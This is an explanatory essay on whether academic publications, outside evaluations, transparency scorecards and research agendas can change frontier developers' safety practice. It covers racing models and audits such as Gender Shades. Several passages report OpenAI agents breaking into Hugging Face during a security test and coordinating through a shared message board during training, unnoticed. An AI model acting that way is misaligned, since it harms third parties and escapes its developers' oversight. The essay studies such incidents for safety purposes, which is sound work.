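# Academic collaboration as a way to influence frontier AI safety when companies and governments are reluctant

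## How academic work can reach the companies that build frontier AI

A small number of companies build nearly all frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. University researchers and the nonprofit institutes that publish with them study these models from outside and try to make them safer, but they have almost no formal power over the developers. They can publish, test, criticise, teach and agree with colleagues elsewhere on what needs studying, in the hope that a developer will train, test or release its models differently. Academic collaboration here means research that university researchers do or publish jointly with each other, nonprofit institutes or companies, including across borders. Whether it can change anything matters most when developers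 and the governments that could regulate them are reluctant to act.

### How the frontier moved from universities to companies

Universities laid much of the groundwork for modern AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that academic psychologists and neuroscientists helped introduce the first artificial neural networks, and that university researchers formalised much of the mathematics by which these networks learn. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the handful of graphics processors, the chips used for training, that a language model needed. Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI followed with the first GPT model in 2018. By 2025, a frontier model took more than 100,000 of these processors and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing.

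Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, credits industry with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Companies and universities built five more together, other organisations built two, and academia alone built one. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The figures come from a database that the research institute Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. It may miss useful university models that few people cite, but a different selection rule seems unlikely to close a gap of 87 to 1.

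Companies also publish less of their work than they used to. In 2020, about half of notable models had open training code. In 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four.

Companies and well-funded nonprofits also do more and more of the research on AI safety, and since about 2022 developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened control over what their staff may publish. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff had reviewed papers for unflattering implications. Many academics believe that serious work on the best models now requires a company job, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial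 Intelligence* that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research, keeping it reproducible and acting as a counterweight to private interests. In that arrangement, developers would still make every decision about their frontier models.

### What safety practice covers

Safety practice is what a developer does to keep its models from causing serious harm. During training, engineers choose the data and rewards that shape a model's behaviour. Before release, the developer tests whether the model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards, and monitors what the model does in use. It also reports its tests and safeguards, usually in a system card, a document published with the model.

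*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Under OpenAI's policy, for instance, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development. Nine policies contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a company can pass its own tests by making little effort to find dangerous abilities. All twelve had provisions for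 updating, so a company can also loosen its commitments.

### Five routes of influence

A route of influence is a way for academic work to change what a developer or a state does. The most familiar route is publication. A researcher shows that models have a flaw, or that a technique removes it, and people at the company read the result and act on it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR investigated, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited its report in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when arguing that the whole industry must slow down.

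Outside tests apply to a particular model or company, and the deeper ones need the developer's permission. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's.

Public pressure affects a company's reputation, which in turn influences customers, recruits and legislators. Academics try to apply this pressure through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which they score developers on how much they disclose.

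Academic work can also reach companies through the researchers they hire, who bring their training and convictions with them. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

Scientists from several institutions, companies or countries can also agree on a joint research agenda, or list of priorities, as they did in the Singapore Consensus of 2025. An agenda can steer funding and attention, and it gives rivals a technical subject that they can discuss without first settling their other disputes.

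In practice, these routes overlap. Test results become findings once the testers publish them, and METR's tests and reports also reach companies through personal ties, because its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. This makes it difficult to credit a change at a company to one route alone.

### Four kinds of reluctance

Developers hold back for different reasons, and a route that answers one reason may do nothing about another.

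Sometimes a developer does not know that it has a problem. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Findings and tests are the natural way to reveal such problems, but they work only if researchers can see where the problem starts. The message board arose in training, which outsiders rarely get to observe. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators therefore covers training processes as well as finished models.

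A developer may also know of a problem but not want to spend money or staff time, or delay a release, to fix it. Another paper proving that the problem exists will not help much. A paper describing a fix that takes less money or time might, and so might public pressure, which makes doing nothing worse for the company. Hiring can have a similar effect. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story makes his company look good, but the mechanism is plausible wherever companies compete for the same few researchers.

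Fear of falling behind rivals is harder to address. A company in this position might adopt a safeguard if its competitors did too, but it will not go first. It needs an agreement and a way to check that the others keep to it. Joint agendas can lay out the technical work needed for such an agreement, although they are not binding. Outside tests can be used to check compliance, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support, which academics cannot provide.

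Finally, a developer may refuse outside scrutiny to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment. That rules out collaboration with its staff and any test that needs its consent. Researchers can still study the models it releases. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets outside programs send queries to a model. For others, they published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. Public pressure doesn't require the company's permission either, and employees who favour openness can argue for it from inside.

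A company usually has several of these motives at once, and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. For example, a company that fears its rivals has an incentive to say it doubts the evidence.

### Where companies and governments stood in late 2026

In METR's December 2025 comparison, Anthropic was one of the eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

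The United States government gave the same reason. In May 2026 President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he did not want to get in the way of that. He later signed a version that Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with the companies.

Then some of the companies' leaders asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another frontier developer, both responded favourably. Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters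 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Congress was no more likely to act at that point, and Garekar (2026) described it as divided and inactive in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

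On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord provides for four layers of control in each company: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes clear that it is not legally enforceable. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company's external evaluator could therefore be a university group with its own methods, or a firm the company is more comfortable with.

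Since then, most developments have favoured caution. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. He asked Congress for a law that would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal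 standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These are real concessions, if the companies carry them out. Six weeks is a substantial delay among competitors who are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart". But the evidence for the delay is Anthropic's own announcement, and the company chose it nine months after giving up a rule that could have required one. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Some legislators think this position is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

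### What would count as success

Uptake is a documented change in a developer's practice that follows from outside research. Frontier safety policies look like a good example. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025.

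For uptake to count as influence, the change must also be one that would not have happened anyway, which is much harder to show. Companies that expected regulation had their own reasons to write safety policies, and they made their Seoul promises at a meeting of governments. Amodei's change of mind is also hard to attribute. He writes that the idea of a pause, which campaigners called for in a 2023 open letter, "made little sense back then" because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He says the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack persuaded him. METR's investigation supplied a detailed independent account of that attack, but his essay does not show whether he would have written the same thing from OpenAI's account alone.

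The last condition is that risk falls. A developer can adopt a safeguard but apply it loosely, or withdraw it later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It can also treat a safer model as a reason to release sooner or to give the model more power, which is known as risk compensation. Researchers can rarely measure risk directly, because the accidents they most want to prevent are rare or have never happened. They usually measure a company's practices instead, such as what it discloses, which tests it runs and how long it waits. They then have to argue separately that those practices reduce risk. Anthropic's six weeks, for instance, will make its next model safer only if its engineers use them to find and fix faults they would otherwise have missed.

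## What theory predicts about outside knowledge and reluctant developers

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how competing companies or states behave when safety becomes cheaper, or when they learn more about each other. Most of these models assume that competitors care mainly about winning, an assumption that fits reluctant developers fairly well. The models prove only that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, so observation is needed to tell whether those assumptions hold at OpenAI or Google.

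### Why companies underinvest in safety knowledge

A published safety method is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for others and its supplier cannot keep anyone from using it. One company pays for all the research, and its rivals get the method free. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and saves each of three developers $15 million in accident costs. Together they would come out $15 million ahead, but any one of them would lose $15 million by paying for it alone, so each waits for the others.

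Many of the people a safer system would protect are outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by international experts, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far a company can get paid for safety that benefits others. One provider sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses bear the cost of accidents and will pay more for a safer system. The provider's fees therefore give it some of the benefit of its safety spending, but not all, so it may spend less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The businesses generally spend more than would maximise that profit on their own safety training, which helps only themselves,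 so any shortage is in the shared system. The model covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The shortage is probably worse for catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be paying customers.

University researchers receive grants and salaries whether or not anyone buys their results, and they earn credit by publishing first, so a method that every company copies is a success for them. Companies could instead pool their own research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, incident reports and exchanges of alignment methods among the options. But he warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter companies even where their fear of it is unfounded. A university can publish its research without such an agreement.

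The argument applies only to knowledge that is useful outside the company that produced it. A fix for a fault in one developer's training process may be useless to everyone else, and outsiders are unlikely to find it. Free university research may also replace company research, since a company can wait for an academic to solve the problem. Companies do publish safety research, as Delaney and co-authors' review documents, which suggests that they get a private benefit from publishing, such as recruits or a better reputation. The public-good account would be wrong if developers spent as freely on safety work that helps their rivals as on work that protects only their own products.

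### The safety-performance model

Even if universities supply safety knowledge free, a developer still has to choose what to do with it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a similar choice. Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (an amount x) and safety (an amount y). These produce a level of performance p and a level of safety s:

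p = B · x^β

s = A · y^α / p^θ

B and A measure how productive the spending is, while β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to more of it. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Every gain in performance reduces safety if θ is positive, but has no effect on safety if θ is zero.

The safety level s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. In the basic version every developer can cause a disaster independently, and σ is the chance that none does. With two developers at 90% each, σ is 81% and the probability of disaster is 19%. A developer's chance of winning the market, q, is its share of the total performance. Its expected payoff is:

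u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

The first term is the prize, worth 1, multiplied by the chance of winning it without a disaster. The developer then subtracts its expected loss from a disaster, where d is the loss if one happens, and its computing bill. Each developer chooses x and y to maximize u, given what the others choose.

Jensen and colleagues then change the price of computing and find that, for identical developers, cheaper computing raises the risk of disaster if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. A developer that quadruples both kinds of spending then doubles its performance, and the extra safety spending directly doubles s. If θ is 2, the doubled performance also divides s by four, so the odds of avoiding disaster fall by half. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 40%.

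The paper checks this condition with a numerical solver at many parameter values but does not prove it. It also gives no estimate of θ for catastrophic failures. The closest evidence it cites is that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they grow. The condition would fail if θ turned out to be high and a general fall in computing prices still made similar developers safer.

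A safety discovery by academics would raise A, the productivity of safety spending, rather than change the price of computing, which academics do not set. Jensen and colleagues vary A mainly to study developers who disagree about it. A developer that overestimates A underestimates how much money safety takes, and so sees less need to spend on it. An outside test that exposes the mistake should make that developer spend more, even if the testers offer no fix.

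### When a safety discovery lowers risk

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu and colleagues studied discoveries that help every company in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. According to a summary by Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of their model, a breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build a more capable and riskier system to beat their rivals. Competition can make this effect, called risk compensation, strong enough to cancel the entire safety gain. Risk can even end up higher than it started, though only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks unlikely to hold in practice. The exception is when companies have reached a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then go straight into lower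 risk.

A simple game with invented numbers reproduces both outcomes. Two identical developers each choose how capable a system to build. As in Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Each developer has a safety team of fixed size, so a more capable system gets less protection. Every 3 points of performance add 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster.

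If its rival builds a 100-point system, a developer does best by building one too. It then has a 50% chance of winning and a 67% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, for a payoff of 0.333. At either 90 or 110 points it would get 0.332. Both developers therefore build 100-point systems, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

University researchers then publish a method that halves the safety work needed to keep any system at a given level of risk. It now takes 6 points of performance to add 1 percentage point of risk. If a shortage of chips prevents both developers from going above 100 points, they stay there and the risk falls to 17%. Without that limit, a developer that moves to 150 points while its rival stays at 100 raises its payoff from 0.417 to 0.450. The rival responds, and neither has a reason to stop until both reach 200 points. The risk is then back at 33% and each developer's payoff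 is back at 0.333, so both would have preferred an agreement to stay at 100.

| Invented example | Performance of each system | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 33% |
| After it, with performance limited to 100 | 100 | 17% |
| After it, with no limit | 200 | 33% |
| No limit, and both wrongly believe the method works | 200 | 67% |

In the last row, the method is useless but both developers trust it. If a university test exposed the failure, they would go back to building 100-point systems, which would halve the risk. The working method could not halve the risk without a limit on performance. Making a disaster worse for the companies also helps. If each of them also lost 1 in a disaster, they would build 60-point systems before the discovery and 120-point systems after it, and the risk would be 20% both times.

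The gain disappears completely in this game because the method protects powerful systems as well as modest ones. If it worked only up to 100 points, both developers would stay there even without a limit, because going further would lose them the protection. Researchers who worry about risk compensation therefore have a reason to work on the systems that companies are about to release anyway.

The benefit of outside safety knowledge depends largely on whether concern about safety is already holding developers back. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already building the most capable systems they can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly concludes that if rival states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse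 the benefit of making those technologies safer.

Frontier safety policies are designed to create this situation. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a cheaper safeguard can let the company release a model at the "High" threshold sooner. Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests that safety now constrains at least one developer. If the theory is right, small safety discoveries are worth less as developers become more cautious, unless something else limits performance.

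However, companies may not weigh safety against performance this neatly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that the amount of usefulness lost to a safety measure is an important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. A company that ignores a fix for political reasons, even though it would sacrifice little usefulness, gains no safety that it could trade for performance. The theory of risk compensation would look doubtful if developers that were holding back for safety adopted a safeguard that sacrificed much less usefulness, but kept their planned release dates and the limits on what their systems may do.

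### Knowing who is ahead

Universities and institutes also publish tests of how capable each developer's systems are, so competitors can tell whether they are ahead or behind. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask when such knowledge makes a race safer. In the paper's model, two states start with different research capabilities, and each gives up some performance for safety. The paper compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public.

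States compete less when public information shows they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win when it shows they are close. Public information is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. In the main simulation, public information stops being safer at a decisiveness of 6, on a scale where 0 makes the race a coin toss.

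They illustrate this with two episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that build-up. In the second episode, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a narrow gap, and the United States sped up its own programme. These cases were chosen to fit the model's categories, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

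If the leading AI companies are as close together as Amodei says, then in this model publishing capability rankings would raise risk when a small lead is enough to win the market, and probably lower it otherwise. If developers in a race where a small lead wins learned that they were level and responded by testing for longer, that would be evidence against the model.

Developers that can see what the others are doing may also be able to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the danger is low, and they may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When it is high, each holds back as long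 as the other does, and racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one company would gain by changing course alone.

Faster safety research favours restraint in this model because companies give up less profit by waiting for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, and that the danger is constant once they get ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half their top speed, keeping pace with it pays at least as well as racing once the annual danger reaches about 5%. If it moves at three-quarters of their top speed, 2.5% is enough. The companies still move faster when safety research does, but they do not get ahead of it. Even very fast safety research does not rule out racing, though, because a company that expects its rival to race may do the same.

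Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay if they were free to report what they saw. The theory's weakest assumption is that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach much about alignment implies that slowing frontier development can also slow safety research. The theory would be wrong if companies that could see each other's internal systems, and agreed that the danger was high, raced anyway.

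Sharing the capability research itself would go further than revealing who has it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses top scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule on research speed lengthens it to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace as under the rule.

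The 18 months and the 75% are judgements Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison matters more than the figures. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. In the model, safety audits like those in the White House accord may lower risk through better safety work, but they don't change the incentive to race. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan's account would look weaker if the other developers fully matched Anthropic's delay without an agreement.

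*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the maximum private risk varied across three treatments. The finding in the title fits the most decisive version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which the state that is behind chooses less safety than the leader. However, a company board with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from people in an experiment.

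### Whether a company can use outside research

All these models assume that a developer understands a discovery as soon as it is public. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal questioned this assumption in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. That ability depends on what the firm's employees already know. Companies do research partly to stay able to understand other people's discoveries.

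Cohen and Levinthal supported the theory with survey data from American manufacturers. Firms spent more on their own research when they relied on basic science, which takes more work to apply, than when they relied on outside knowledge closer to their needs. They also argued that a firm that stops investing in a field may not notice when the field later becomes important. Knowledge must also spread within the firm, so an expert is of little use if colleagues don't consult them.

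The theory therefore predicts that a paper on AI safety will change practice only where the company employs people who can read it, reproduce it and explain it to those who run training and releases. Frontier developers employ many machine-learning researchers, so they can probably absorb technical papers in that field easily. Findings from biosecurity or the social sciences may be harder for them to absorb. Hiring and publication should also complement each other, because each safety researcher who joins a company makes later papers more useful there. Companies with few safety staff will be the hardest to reach through publications.

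A reluctant developer may have the absorptive capacity to understand a paper and still ignore it, whereas Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms that wanted to profit from outside knowledge. Companies that hire safety experts may also have cared more about safety to begin with, so a correlation between employing experts and adopting findings would be weak evidence that the experts caused the uptake. A better test is a company that loses its specialists for an unrelated reason, such as a rival's higher salaries. If it kept adopting findings in their field just as quickly, the theory would be wrong for that field.

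### When governments listen to experts

Peter Haas developed the corresponding theory for states in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Haas argued that officials turn to such experts when they face a technical problem whose consequences they cannot predict, often after a crisis. The experts explain the problem and help officials work out where their country's interests lie. Their influence lasts longer if they gain posts in government. When members of the same community advise several rival states, they can help those states cooperate. Haas's article introduced a journal issue that included cases on ozone and nuclear arms control.

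Haas expected members of such a community to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their shared beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would keep pressing its interests. AI researchers only partly fit this description. Many agree that advanced systems need better testing, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether development should slow. Many also work for the companies that governments would regulate, which makes it harder for officials to tell expert advice from commercial interest.

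Uncertainty alone may not make officials ask for advice. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of shock that should send them to experts, yet two months later Trump rejected a slowdown because he was confident that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Haas's theory can explain this, since a leader who feels sure of the national interest has little reason to consult anyone. But unless uncertainty can be identified before the decision, the theory could explain any outcome. Strong evidence against it would be governments that admitted they were uncertain, heard experts who agreed with each other, and still followed the position of their largest AI companies, whether or not those experts held government posts.

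## Before-and-after studies of public audits and scorecards

The most direct way to learn whether publication changes what companies do is to measure their behavior, publish the results and measure again. Researchers have done this for face-analysis software, AI developers' openness about their models, and the time software vendors take to fix security flaws. To show that a change would not have happened anyway, researchers also need a control group of similar companies that the publication did not cover, measured at the same two times.

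### A face-analysis audit and its repeat

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit of this kind. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so a product could score well on these sets and still fail on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of politicians balanced by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

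Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions had error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Overall error rates fell by less, 5.72 to 8.3 points, because the products had made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men to begin with.

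The repeat audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested in the first audit. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. None of the three companies named in the first audit could still be above 17% for darker-skinned women, because the worst had started at 34.7% and each had improved by at least 17.7 points. Without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, the published results don't show whether the named companies had overtaken them or had been ahead all along.

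Estimating the effect of being named requires subtracting the unnamed companies' improvement from that of the named companies. The unnamed companies' improvement is unknown, but some arithmetic narrows it down. To match even the smallest gain among the named companies, Amazon's product would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women at the time of the first audit, close to the error rate of random guessing. Kairos's product would have had to start at about 40%, worse than any product in the first audit. If neither started above 34.7%, the highest error rate in that audit, Amazon improved by at most 3.3 percentage points and Kairos by at most 12.2. The named companies therefore probably improved more.

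That still does not show that the audit caused the improvements. The researchers did not choose the three companies at random, and Microsoft or IBM may already have been preparing a better version. Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor (2023) write in Communications of the ACM that the study "does not prove" that the audit caused the response. They also mention a blog post in which Microsoft described changing its training data and testing so that the product would perform comparably across skin tones and genders. Microsoft chose what to include in that post, but the changes match the fault the audit had found, and Microsoft announced them after the audit came out.

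According to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, Buolamwini privately sent Amazon preliminary results and heard nothing back. When she and Raji tested the product again a couple of months later, it had not improved. Amazon had only about two months to react, while the companies named in the public audit had several, so this is weak evidence that a private warning achieves less than a public audit.

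Amazon disputed the results after they were published. Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud business, told FedScoop that the researchers had tested an outdated version. He also said that a test of facial analysis, which detects features of a face, could not support conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. VentureBeat reports that Amazon's own tests of an updated version found "no difference" in gender classification across ethnicities. If Amazon was right, a company outside the original audit also fixed the problem, either because of the letter or in the ordinary course of development. That would weaken the contrast between named and unnamed companies. But Amazon ran its test internally, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

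### Three editions of a transparency scorecard

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates the openness of companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created it in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and the history of the first two.

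The scorecard has 100 questions, called indicators, each with a written standard for a satisfactory answer. Two examples are whether the company discloses how much computing it used in the final training run and whether it names the outside organisations that tested the model before release. A company scores one point for each indicator it satisfies.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
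|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, researchers' search for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the researchers sent each company its provisional scores and let it contest them. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to report on themselves. The companies used these reports to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used to train their flagship models. Several also explained how they enforce their rules for users, and others gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

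It is easier to credit academics with these disclosures than with the improvements at Microsoft and IBM, because the companies made the disclosures in documents written for the Index. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. It is less clear whether bad scores in 2023 prompted the disclosures. AI21 Labs scored only 25 that year, and about half of its 2024 points came from new information. But the share was similar for Aleph Alpha and Writer, which the first edition had not scored, so a direct request and the prospect of a public ranking were evidently enough to persuade them.

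The Index may also influence companies through legislation, which does not depend on their goodwill. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own influence, and they do not trace which provisions came from the Index.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

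In 2025 the average fell by 17 points, which cancelled most of the previous year's gain. Some of the fall came from adding four companies that had not been scored before, all of which did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also raised the bar for several indicators and added new ones, so that companies would have to disclose more useful information. All seven indicators on monitoring a model after release were new, as were six of the seven on how people use the model. One of the new monitoring indicators is whether the company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith outside testers. A company that got no points for the new indicators had not necessarily become more secretive.

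The six companies that appear in all three editions give a fairer comparison, although they too answered different questions in 2025. Compared with 2024, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. AI21 Labs lost fewer than 10 and scored 66, up from 25 in 2023. Tougher questions could easily account for losses as small as Amazon's or Google's. They explain Meta's result less convincingly, because Meta lost about half its score while answering the same questions as the others. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. High scores were still possible on the new questions, since IBM scored 95 and Writer also improved on its 2024 result.

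The best evidence of a real decline comes from the indicators on computing, because the indicators themselves changed little. Companies had become more open about computing in 2024, but in 2025 it was among the areas where they disclosed least. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power and energy used in its training, and the resulting carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The researchers contacted a somewhat different set of companies each time, but Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own reports in 2024, left the researchers to prepare them in 2025. This change alone can lower a score, because researchers may miss information that a company would have pointed out. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its 2024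 score, and it is impossible to tell how much of that drop came from Mistral disclosing less. On balance, some companies did become less open, but by less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests.

In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low place but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking may have limited influence on them. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not frontier developers. They sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. xAI, which is a frontier developer, came joint last.

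### Does publishing a software flaw speed up the repair?

The face-analysis audits and the Index together cover only about two dozen companies. Software security offers many more cases and allows a direct comparison between reporting a flaw privately to the company and disclosing it publicly.

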